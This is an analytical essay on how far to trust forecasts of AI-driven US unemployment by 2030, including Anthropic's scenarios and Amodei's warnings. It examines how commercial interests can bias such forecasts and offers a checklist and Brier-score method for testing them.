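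Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey may have missed the people who expect the fastest progress, and that respondents who chose "rapid" could have been imagining different machines. Cunningham compared published forecasts that cover a wider range of opinion, and the lowest and highest clearly assume different technology. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional labor and capital do not explain. At the high end, a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek, who later led the work on the Anthropic scenarios, describes an economy in which AI can do nearly all human work, productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year, and wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

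Some economists in the survey do expect large effects. About a quarter forecast growth of at least 5 percent a year under rapid progress, and their median forecast for participation in that case is 56.6 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for the other economists. The respondents from all groups who expected the most growth think that AI will make major scientific discoveries before 2030 and that these will outweigh an aging population and political conflict, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey.

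AI agents have also improved a great deal since the survey opened, as their scores on the Remote Labor Index show. The same economists would probably now give rapid progress more than a 14 percent chance. But even if they gave it a 50 percent chance, their median answers would imply expected unemployment of only about 5.5 percent. They would have to change their views on adoption and re-employment to expect a rate close to 10 percent.

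### Official bodies, banks and markets

Government forecasters expect less unemployment than the economists in the survey. In December 2025 the median Federal Reserve official projected US unemployment of 4.2 percent at the end of 2028 and in the longer run. In early 2026 the Congressional Budget Office and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll by the Philadelphia Fed, both projected rates between 4 and 4.5 percent in the late 2020s.

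The economists' 5.0 percent is higher for reasons that have little to do with AI, since they give the same figure under slow AI progress. Official projections usually assume the economy returns to normal after the next year or two and do not try to predict when the next recession will come, but an all-things-considered forecast has to allow for one.

The Congressional Budget Office projects that labor force participation will average 62.4 percent from 2025 to 2029, and the consulting firm Deloitte projects 62.0 percent. Both are above the economists' forecast of 61.0 percent for the start of 2030. The actual rate had already fallen to about 61.8 percent by November 2026, partly because the population is aging and immigration has slowed, so a fall to 61 percent by 2030 would not be evidence of an AI effect.

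In 2025, the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked its panel of leading economists whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most panelists agreed that productivity would rise but were unsure by how much. The panelists answered on a scale from agreement to disagreement, so their answers cannot be converted into an unemployment rate.

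Private forecasters have been more specific about lost jobs. Goldman Sachs estimated in August 2025 that wide use of AI would eventually displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers, but that unemployment would rise by only about half a percentage point during the transition because most of them would find other work. In January 2026 the research firm Forrester projected that AI and other automation would eliminate about 6 percent of US jobs, or 10.4 million, by 2030. Unemployment would reach nearly 10 percent if none of the displaced workers found another job, and about 8 percent if a third of them did. The two firms expect similar job losses, and the difference between half a point and several points of unemployment comes from how quickly those workers find new jobs. Goldman Sachs finances AI companies and Forrester sells advice on adopting AI, so both have a commercial interest in AI.

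Prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, are more useful for forecasting next month's unemployment rate than the rate in 2030. A contract on 2030 ties up a trader's money for more than three years, so few traders have reason to correct a price that looks wrong. Prices for unlikely events also tend to be too high. A price of 5 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if unemployment passes 10 percent would therefore be weak evidence of a 5 percent chance.

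### What the public expects

The public gave rapid AI progress the highest probability of any group in the Karger survey and forecast the lowest unemployment, at 4.3 percent. However, in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 64 percent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 percent of AI experts. Many people may expect the losses to come after 2030, or may base their forecasts on the current unemployment rate.

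Anthropic's August 2026 survey asked 10,980 American adults about the inputs to an unemployment forecast rather than the rate itself. Korinek and colleagues then put the median answers into their model, which gave an unemployment rate of 4.6 percent in 2030. That matches their substantial scenario and is close to the 4.3 percent that the public forecast when Karger and colleagues asked directly.

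The 4.6 percent figure reflects Anthropic's model as much as public opinion, because no respondent had to name an unemployment rate. Using median answers also obscures the views of people who expect the worst. In the model, unemployment rises steeply only when several inputs are high at once. If a third of the public held the assumptions of each scenario, the median person's assumptions would imply 4.6 percent, but the average of everyone's implied rates would be 6.8 percent. A policymaker who wants to know how much risk people see would need the average.

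### How far to trust these forecasts

The Karger survey is small. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147, or 3 percent, completed the survey, and 121 remained after the researchers removed people who did not meet their criteria. The economists who agreed to spend a working day on questions about AI may well differ from the thousands who did not. They were younger than the economists invited, and 60 percent were based in Europe, compared with 41 percent of those invited. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other prominent economists whom the researchers had hoped to include in larger numbers. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location lowered the economists' forecast for participation under rapid progress from 60.0 to 59.3 percent.

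The survey's design may have pulled answers toward the past. Respondents saw a chart of historical data next to each question, which Karger and colleagues suggest may have anchored them. The researchers paid experts $100 an hour and offered prizes for the best written reasoning, but nobody earned more for being accurate.

The funding came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that spends heavily on reducing the risks of advanced AI. The results were mild, although one might expect a funder with that concern to welcome alarming ones.

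A bigger reason for caution is that professional forecasters predict ordinary years well and turning points badly. Economists at the International Monetary Fund and their co-authors examined 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 and found that the consensus of private forecasters had predicted only five by April of the previous year. In the autumn of 2007 most Federal Reserve officials expected US unemployment of 4.7 to 4.9 percent in late 2010, but it was 9.5 percent. Forecasters also sometimes overestimate unemployment. In December 2022 the median Fed official expected a rate of 4.6 percent a year later, but it was 3.8 percent.

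Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2 percent chance, and experts about 9 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. If economists are right that adoption is only loosely connected to AI progress, an error in forecasting progress would matter less for unemployment than an error in forecasting adoption. But that connection is the part of their forecast with the least evidence. No economy has yet had AI that outperforms people at most tasks, so economists base their expectation of slow adoption on how electricity, cars and computers spread.

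## How commercial interests can shape a forecast

Many forecasts about AI and jobs come from authors who gain or lose money, influence or reputation depending on whether people believe them. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Goldman Sachs, which has published its own estimate of AI job losses, helped sell them. Such interests can bias a forecast without anyone lying. An author can choose the convenient end of the range for each assumption or leave out an unwelcome result. Companies also tend to hire people who already believe in the product, and these people may sincerely make the same errors as someone trying to sell it.

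### What Anthropic could gain and lose by warning

Investors may pay more for an AI company if they expect it to take over a large share of human work. Nolan's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market, the annual revenue it would have if it captured every possible sale, was more than $30 trillion. Anthropic reportedly counted all the work that AI models could do. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that the market for such products is "essentially the labor market for that work output."

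A prediction that AI will replace office workers is therefore very close to a claim that Anthropic's market is enormous. World output is about $120 trillion a year and workers receive a little over half of it, so $30 trillion is nearly half of all pay worldwide. By comparison, AI does 30 percent of American work in 2030 in Anthropic's own extreme scenario, and the company's reported sales target for the end of the decade, about $200 billion a year, is less than 1 percent of the $30 trillion. Market estimates like this have a poor reputation. In 2019 Uber put its market at $6 trillion by counting all travel by private car and public transport. Brunicki expects professional investors to ignore the $30 trillion and build their own revenue forecasts, but thinks small investors may take it at face value.

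A warning can also create urgency among customers. An insurer that expects its competitors to manage with half as many junior staff has a reason to buy AI now, and Anthropic needs such buyers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and commitments to buy $895.4 billion of computing capacity, or about 13 years of revenue at that rate. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) notes that the company must make some of these payments whatever the demand, while its customers can cut their usage quickly. Anthropic thus has a strong interest in fast adoption, and a weaker one in whether AI replaces workers or helps them, since both bring in revenue.

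A company that warns of unemployment may also gain influence over policy, because officials consult the people who raised a problem early. One of Anthropic's proposals would expand government-backed investment accounts and let them hold more kinds of assets. Anthropic points out that the accounts can currently hold only index funds, "not a stake in AI companies." Allowing such stakes would share the profits of AI more widely and create millions of potential buyers for shares like Anthropic's.

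Finally, a reputation for candor helps Anthropic recruit staff and win governments' trust, and is part of its appeal to investors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a securities filing from November, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. The seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake will elect most of the board. This structure protects Amodei from investors who would prefer a different message, although the founders' wealth still depends on the share price.

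An AI company could also lose money by warning about unemployment. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models, and added, "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest." At third-quarter 2026 revenue, a 3 percent tax would come to about $510 million, nearly doubling that quarter's operating loss of $567 million.

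Public anger could cost AI companies more, and in Anthropic's own polling, job loss is the top-ranked fear about AI among both Democrats (67 percent) and Republicans (62 percent). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company tells investors its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the company also warns that opponents may use its public statements about AI risks against it in court.

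Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Two days earlier, it had expected a price of $70 to $78. Nobody can tell whether buyers would have paid more or less if Amodei had never mentioned unemployment.

### Who gains from reassurance

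For an AI company, a reassuring forecast has roughly the opposite benefits and drawbacks of an alarming one. Governments have less reason to tax or slow the technology, and employers can more easily introduce AI to staff who don't expect it to take their jobs. But the forecast creates less urgency, and the company loses credibility if the layoffs come after all.

The timing of Anthropic's statements about jobs doesn't reveal a strategy in either direction. Amodei's remarks about people expanding the last 10 percent of their jobs date from May 2026, the company filed confidentially to go public around the start of June, and its head of economics published his reassuring essay in July. Those calmer statements came at a convenient time, but Amodei also warned of "significant enduring job loss" in June, within days of the filing.

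Other authors have interests on both sides too:

| Author | Possible gain from predicting large job losses | Possible gain from reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Companies buy more chips if they think AI can replace staff | Governments have less reason to restrict AI |
| Consultancies | Worried executives pay for advice on restructuring | Executives pay for help in training staff to use AI |
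| Banks | A large market for AI supports high share prices, and dramatic news makes clients trade | Light regulation and calm markets make AI shares and loans easier to sell |
| Think tanks | Press coverage, and grants from donors who worry about AI | Grants from technology donors, and access to governments that want growth |
| Critics of the industry | Unions and campaigners gain members and support for regulation | Writers who call AI overhyped sell books and newsletters |

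Skeptics can have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects Amodei's forecast, but in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it profits if Anthropic grows. Fred Hickey, who called the $30 trillion figure "nonsense" on X, edits an investment newsletter whose readers may well be looking for a skeptic.

Banks have an especially direct interest. Anthropic's *S-1*, the original filing from October, lists Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares to investors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter by a former Goldman employee, reports that Goldman led the offering and that another twenty banks took part. Goldman's 2025 forecast had AI displacing 6 to 7 percent of American workers while unemployment rose by only half a percentage point. This combination suits a seller of AI shares because it implies that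 AI will do a great deal of work while giving governments little unemployment to react to. Goldman's interest is a reason to look closely at how quickly it assumed displaced workers would find jobs, but it does not make the forecast wrong. The independent economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also expected a small rise in unemployment.

### The charge of scaremongering

Amodei himself raised the accusation of hype in the Axios interview. He described "a very strange set of dynamics" in which the makers of a technology tell people to worry about it and critics answer, "You're just hyping it up." He said the critics should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" That is a fair reason to prepare for heavy job losses, but it isn't evidence that they will happen, because anyone can ask the same question about any warning.

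Huang put it more harshly in Paris in June 2025, when he said Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. The next month, Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that this was an "outrageous lie." He said Anthropic publishes its safety practices so that other companies will copy them. He also rejected the label "doomer," saying that his father had died of an illness for which doctors found a far better treatment a few years later.

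David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means a company shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by supporting requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million from California's AI safety law. That addresses the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, but doesn't rule out an advantage over mid-sized competitors. Sacks was also complaining about safety rules, and his theory fits the jobs warning less well because a tax on AI revenue would cost the most successful seller the most.

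Critics often accuse AI companies of "doom marketing," which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explains as hyping products as so good that they are bad. The article contrasts this charge with a blog post in which Anthropic suggested, days after filing to go public, that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Companies rarely advertise by proposing to sell less, but Anthropic made its suggestion conditional on its global peers agreeing and on someone being able to enforce the agreement, so it committed the company to little.

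Mowshowitz (2026) makes the opposite accusation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arguing that Anthropic plays down the danger of AI to investors to "sound as much as possible like a normal company." In response to the charge that it profits from displacement, Anthropic writes, "We are not seeking job displacement. We are working to prevent or minimize it." It adds that it is willing to help pay for the responses it recommends.

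A serious weakness of the marketing theory is that it doesn't explain why Anthropic warned of unemployment and its competitors didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta sell similar products to similar customers and would gain as much if people imagined a large market for AI, but their executives published no such warnings, and several disputed Amodei's. The difference must come from something particular to Anthropic, whether that is Amodei's convictions, the value of a brand built on caution, or both.

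### What sponsors did in other fields

The best evidence on how funding affects results comes from medicine. In a review for Cochrane, which evaluates medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favorable results 27 percent more often than other studies, and favorable conclusions 34 percent more often. If 50 of 100 independent trials favored a drug, about 64 of 100 sponsored trials would.

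The sponsored trials scored no worse on standard checks of method, and slightly better on blinding (hiding from patients and doctors who gets which treatment). The bias probably enters through choices those checks miss, such as which rival drug to test against, at what dose, and which results to publish. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90 percent of the company-funded comparisons of newer antipsychotic drugs they examined. One drug beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first, depending on which company paid for the trial.

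The comparison with drug trials also applies to economic models. Korinek and colleagues could have done every calculation correctly and still have reached 11.9 or 3.9 percent unemployment, because the result depends on inputs they had to choose. They published all three scenarios and showed how changing the inputs affects the results, which gives readers much more information than a favorable drug trial does. Unlike a drug company, which wants its drug to work, an AI company can benefit from either a high or a low unemployment forecast, so knowing who paid for a forecast doesn't tell a reader whether to adjust it up or down.

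Stock analysts offer a close comparison for the banks. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999) studied "buy" recommendations on companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Shares recommended by the bank that had underwritten the offering did worse afterward than shares recommended by banks with no such tie. Investors discounted the underwriters' advice a little, but not enough. In 2003 ten large banks paid about $1.4 billion to settle US regulators' charges that their investment-banking business had influenced their research. This evidence applies directly to what underwriters publish about Anthropic's shares. It applies less to a bank's unemployment forecast, though estimates of AI companies' revenue depend directly on estimates of how much work AI can take over.

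Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2005) compared traffic forecasts with actual traffic for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Nine in ten rail forecasts were too high, and on average about half the predicted passengers turned up. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20 percent, but some were too high and others too low. Uncertainty alone should produce errors in both directions, so the one-sided errors for rail suggest bias. Flyvbjerg blames a mixture of sincere optimism and deliberate exaggeration by promoters competing for public money. In an earlier study of 258 projects, he and his colleagues found similarly one-sided errors in cost estimates, with rail projects costing 45 percent more than planned on average.

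Railway promoters overstated the benefits and understated the costs. AI companies have a similar reason to overstate how fast businesses will adopt AI and how much output will grow. But unemployment harms society, so a typical promoter would play it down. On this view, Amodei's warning goes against the usual bias, while other executives' reassurances fit it. However, employers may see the job losses he warns about as a benefit, because they would save on salaries.

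Disclosing a conflict of interest protects people less than it seems. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had students estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jar, advised them. Advisers paid for the accuracy of the estimate suggested about $16 on average. Those paid more if the estimate was too high suggested about $20, and those who also had to disclose this incentive suggested about $24. Some apparently exaggerated more because they felt that disclosure gave them permission, or because they expected the estimators to discount their advice. The estimators discounted it too little, and earned less than they would have without the disclosure.

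Amodei's remark that a tax is not in his economic interest is a disclosure of this kind, and it can easily lead a reader to trust the whole forecast more. The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect, because its advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, while journalists will quote Amodei's numbers back to him in 2030.

### When talk is cheap

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) worked out how much an informed person with a stake in the outcome can credibly tell someone else. Economists call such communication cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making a statement and the listener can't check it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker knows the true number but wants the listener to believe a somewhat higher one. The listener knows this when acting on what the speaker says.

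Suppose a company knows how many percentage points AI will add to unemployment by 2030, while everyone else considers any value from 0 to 20 equally likely. The company wants the public to believe a figure 1 point above the truth. If the public believed whatever the company announced, a company that knew the true figure was 6 would announce 7. Once the public learned to subtract a point, the company would announce 8, and soon the public could learn nothing from its exact figures.

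Vague statements survive. With these numbers, the company can credibly send at most three messages:

| Message | True rise in unemployment | What the public should infer on average |
|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 0 to 2.7 points | 1.3 points |
| "Considerable" | 2.7 to 9.3 points | 6 points |
| "Very large" | 9.3 to 20 points | 14.7 points |

The company has no reason to cheat, because the next message up would make the public expect a larger rise than the company wants it to. If the true rise is 2 points, the company would like the public to believe it is 3. "Small" leads the public to believe 1.3 and "considerable" leads it to believe 6, so "small" comes closer to 3. The categories get wider toward the top because the public has to allow for exaggeration there. If the company wanted the public to believe a figure 5 or more points too high, no message would carry any information.

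The model is only a guide, because real forecasters don't know the answer and also care about being right. It does suggest that the direction and rough size of an interested party's forecast are more informative than its exact numbers, so "10 to 20 percent" would mean something like "a lot."

A company's statements are more informative when it can be penalized for false ones. US law lets investors sue over a material error or omission in a registration statement, such as Anthropic's S-1, without having to prove that the company intended it. But companies hardly ever get into trouble for listing too many risks. Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Chakravorti notes that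 the filing lists job displacement as a risk to the business, and Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) quotes its warning that AI could "concentrate power and wealth." A prudent lawyer would include both warnings even if Anthropic thought mass unemployment very unlikely.

A company's spending can be better evidence of what it expects than its statements, if the amount matters to the company. The $350 million that Anthropic pledged for economic research and fellowships is less than two days of its third-quarter revenue. Its $895 billion in computing commitments is far larger, and is strong evidence that the company expects people to use much more AI. It is poor evidence about unemployment, because the investment would pay off just as well if the AI helped workers instead of replacing them.

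### How far a warning should change a reader's mind

A claim can be true even when the person making it profits from it. Vaccine makers profit when people believe that vaccines work, and vaccines do work. Rejecting a forecast because its author gains from it is as much a mistake as accepting it because the author is an expert. But the author's interest affects how surprising the forecast is, and so how much readers can learn from it. If a company would issue a warning whatever it believed, readers learn almost nothing from the warning.

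American courts use the same reasoning. They normally don't accept hearsay, a statement made outside court, as proof of what it asserts. One exception applies when the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to their own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

Suppose that, before hearing any warning, a reader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will push US unemployment to 10 percent by 2030. Suppose also that a company would warn of this 90 percent of the time if it were true and, because warnings are good for business, 60 percent of the time if it were false. In 1,000 such cases, the claim is true in 50, and the company warns in 45 of them. It is false in 950, and the company warns in 570 of them. Of the 615 warnings, 45 are correct, so hearing the warning raises the reader's estimate from 5 to about 7 percent.

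If the company would warn only 10 percent of the time when the claim is false, because warnings are costly, there are 95 false warnings instead of 570. The correct ones are then 45 out of 140, and the reader's belief should rise to about 32 percent. This is Bayes' rule, and the result depends heavily on the rate of false warnings:

| Chance of a warning if the claim is false | Belief after the warning |
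|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 83% |

Nobody knows how likely Amodei would be to give his warning if it were false. He has warned about AI's dangers for years and runs a company known for doing so, which suggests a high probability. The backlash he invited and his competitors' silence suggest a lower one. Between 30 and 60 percent seems reasonable, in which case his warning should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that he is right from 5 percent to between 7 and 14 percent. That is enough to justify looking into the matter, but far too low to expect the unemployment he predicts.

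Readers can also give a warning too much weight if they forget how it reached them. If ten AI executives would each issue a false warning only 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, there is still a 65 percent chance that at least one of them will, and that warning will get the headlines. Learning that "an AI boss" has predicted mass unemployment is then about as weak a piece of evidence as the weak warning in the first example. Repetition can mislead readers in a similar way. Counting four statements by the same person as four independent warnings, each as weak as that one, would raise belief from 5 to 21 percent, although the last three add almost nothing.

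Reassurance from an interested party deserves the same treatment. If an executive would play down job losses 70 percent of the time when the danger is not real and 50 percent when it is, a reader who thought the danger 5 percent likely should lower that estimate only to 3.6 percent after hearing the reassurance.

All these calculations treat the forecast as a statement made without published assumptions or data, as it was in May 2025. When a company publishes both, as Anthropic did in September 2026, readers can examine them directly, and the forecaster's motives matter less.

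## How to test a company's projection

When a company publishes the reasoning behind a projection, readers can check that reasoning without deciding how much to trust the company. Seven questions cover most of what is worth checking. The early ones take minutes to answer, and if a projection fails them, there is often nothing left to check.

1. Is it a forecast or a scenario? Events will eventually test a forecast, but a scenario has to be judged on its assumptions and arithmetic.
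2. Does it have a date, a measure and a probability? Lee (2026), in *Position*, argues that anyone predicting AI's effect on labor has to specify the outcome, the time horizon, and the level, such as a task, a firm or a whole economy. "Half of entry-level jobs" refers to one group of jobs and "20 percent unemployment" to a country, and evidence for the first does not establish the second.
3. Are the method and the data public? With the method, outsiders can find errors and try other inputs. The data matter separately, because a correct formula gives a wrong answer if the numbers going into it are wrong. Anthropic concedes in its June framework that "data from a single company cannot tell the whole story," and wants governments to make AI developers, itself included, report how businesses use their models.
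4. Which assumption produces the headline figure? A reader can find out by replacing each unusual input with an ordinary one and seeing how far the result moves. People who disagree about the projection can then argue about that input.
5. Did outsiders review it, and could they have stopped it? A journal's referees can reject a paper. An economist who comments on a company's draft can improve it but has no say in whether the company publishes it.
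6. Does it match what the company tells investors and what its own economists find? Differences can be innocent, for example if the statements cover different periods, but the company should be able to explain them.
7. How did the author's earlier predictions turn out? Good judgment about technology and good judgment about labor markets are separate skills, so the reader needs to know which one the earlier predictions tested.

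### Scoring a forecast

In 1950, Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a way to grade probability forecasts. In the version most people use now, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

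The table applies the score to one event, US unemployment reaching 10 percent in at least one month between June 2025 and May 2030. That is the mildest reading of what Amodei said could happen.

| Probability given | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Because the score squares the error, forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 20 percent and says so can expect a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. Saying 50 percent to attract attention raises the expected score to 0.25, and saying 5 percent to sound calm raises it to 0.18. In general, someone who believes *p* and announces *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

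Twenty percent is also a useful benchmark. Since 1948, about 20 percent of five-year periods have included a month with unemployment of 10 percent or more, because of the recessions of 1982, 2009 and 2020. Three recessions are too few to estimate a probability reliably, but a forecaster with no opinion about AI could reasonably start at 20 percent. So if unemployment reaches 10 percent by 2030, that alone will be weak evidence that Amodei was right about AI.

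A single outcome is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 5 percent chance and one who gave it 20 percent will both look good. Superforecasters earned the name through their average scores over many questions, and very few people who predict AI's effect on jobs have answered enough questions with deadlines to have a meaningful average.

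Amodei's "could" fits every row of the table. If unemployment stays below 10 percent, his score might be 0.0025 or 0.81, depending on the probability he meant. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, met the same problem in 1951 after his staff wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility." He asked the people who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

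"One to five years" is hard to test for a different reason. Nobody can call the prediction wrong before May 2030, and it doesn't specify how the risk should change in the meantime. If Amodei had meant a 50 percent chance, with a spike in unemployment equally likely at any time, eighteen months without one should have lowered it to about 38 percent. He repeated the range in January 2026 without lowering his forecast. He could reply that he expects the losses to come late, as they do in Anthropic's extreme scenario, but then he should have said so.

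A version of a company's projection that others could score might read: "There is a 30 percent chance that US unemployment will average at least 10 percent over some three-month period before June 2030, and that the rate for office workers will rise by more than the rate for everyone else." The second condition separates AI-driven unemployment from an ordinary recession, in which construction and factory workers usually lose jobs at a higher rate than office workers.

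### How earlier predictions turned out

The best-known estimate in this field comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University concluded that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two." They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged, for each of 70 occupations, whether computers could fully take it over. They then trained an algorithm on those judgments and nine job characteristics, such as the need for negotiation or manual dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They classified any occupation with a probability above 70 percent as high risk.

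Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could do. They wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs computers would eliminate, but many readers took the figure as a forecast of job losses. Employment has since risen from about 144 million to 164 million. Accountants and auditors had a 94 percent probability of automation, yet their numbers grew from about 1.3 million in 2012 to nearly 1.6 million in 2024. Telemarketers, at 99 percent, did lose more than half their jobs. The two decades end in 2033, so the estimate of what computers could do may still prove right. A 2016 OECD paper looked at the tasks individual workers do, which differ a lot within an occupation, and put only 9 percent of American jobs at high risk.

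Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. His prediction was about AI's capability, and the career advice he based on it was bad. In 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, and American hospitals were struggling to fill radiology vacancies.

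Hinton was partly right about capability. In a Swedish trial of 80,000 women, breast screening with AI found at least as many cancers as the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the number of readings by 44 percent. But a 2013 study of hospitals in Vancouver found that radiologists spent only about 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also consult other doctors, carry out procedures and supervise scans. In addition, patients keep having more scans. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been thinking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

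He has since made a broader claim. According to Entrepreneur's *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup*, he said in June 2025 that AI would "replace everybody" in white-collar jobs, with one person and an AI assistant doing the work of ten. He gave no date, so this prediction is harder to check than the one he got wrong.

Amodei has his own record of forecasting AI capability. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. By that autumn, by his account, Claude was writing about 90 percent of the code on many Anthropic teams, while Google put the AI-written share of its code at nearly half. His forecast was roughly right for his own company but too early for the software industry as a whole. Because he hadn't specified whose code he meant, both he and his critics could claim to be right.

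Amodei's coding prediction was about how much code AI would write, not how many programmers would lose their jobs, and he said at the time that people would still have to tell AI what to build. Advertisements for software engineers have risen since May 2025, although the youngest workers in jobs exposed to AI have fared worse. His record therefore gives some reason to believe him about what AI will be able to do, allowing for his optimism about other companies, but almost no information about how well he judges labor markets.

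Coincidences can make a prediction look better than it was. Axios mentioned that Meta announced it would cut 5 percent of its workforce shortly after Mark Zuckerberg predicted that AI would work as a mid-level engineer during 2025. But Zuckerberg had told staff that the cuts were aimed at low performers, and the cuts alone are no evidence that AI can do those employees' work.

Many forecasts of AI capability have been too cautious. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI would do on a set of difficult high-school competition problems. The best system at the time solved about 7 percent of them. The forecasters expected 13 percent by June 2022 and about 50 percent by 2025, but AI had reached 50 percent by June 2022. Forecasters made a similar mistake about the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI researchers have also moved their forecasts earlier.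 When a 2022 survey asked them for the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, their combined answer was 2060. A year later it was 2047.

Forecasts of job losses have more often been too high. The scare of the 2000s over jobs moving abroad rested on the assumption that every job that could be moved would be. Massenkoff and McCrory point out in their note for Anthropic that government forecasts of growth by occupation have got the direction right but added little predictive value beyond extending past trends. They add that economists still disagree about how many jobs industrial robots eliminated, decades after companies installed them.

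These well-known cases are not a fair sample, because people remember spectacular failures better than dull successes. Still, they give readers reason to hesitate before dismissing a prediction of rapid technical progress, and to ask for separate evidence that employers will use the technology and need fewer people as a result. Lee makes the same distinction when he writes that "capability does not imply adoption." These cases do not prove that job losses will always fall short of forecasts. The radiologists in Hinton's forecast kept their jobs because AI could do only part of their work, and a system that could do nearly all of it might have a different effect.

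### Three statements from Anthropic

The table applies the seven checks to Amodei's May 2025 statement, the September 2026 model and McCrory's July 2026 essay.

| Check | Amodei, May 2025 | The model, September 2026 | McCrory, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast or scenario | Forecast, weakened by "could" | Three scenarios | Forecast |
| Date and measure | By May 2030, unemployment of 10–20% | Start of 2030, unemployment of 3.9, 4.6 or 11.9% | July 2027, unemployment not "noticeably" higher because of AI |
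| Probability | None | None | None, though "I don't expect" implies under 50% |
| Method and data | Neither published | All equations and inputs published, some inputs from Claude usage | Mostly official statistics, plus Claude usage |
| Decisive assumption | Displaced workers find almost no other work | For 11.9%, no new tasks, fast adoption and few people changing occupation | AI will leave important tasks to people for another year |
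| Outside review | None | 18 named economists commented, without power to block it | None reported |
| Other company statements | Fits the pitch to investors, but not its economists' data | Modest scenario fits the data so far | Fits the data, but calmer than Amodei |
| Author's record | Good on coding at Anthropic, early elsewhere | First version, nothing to check yet | First check in July 2027 |

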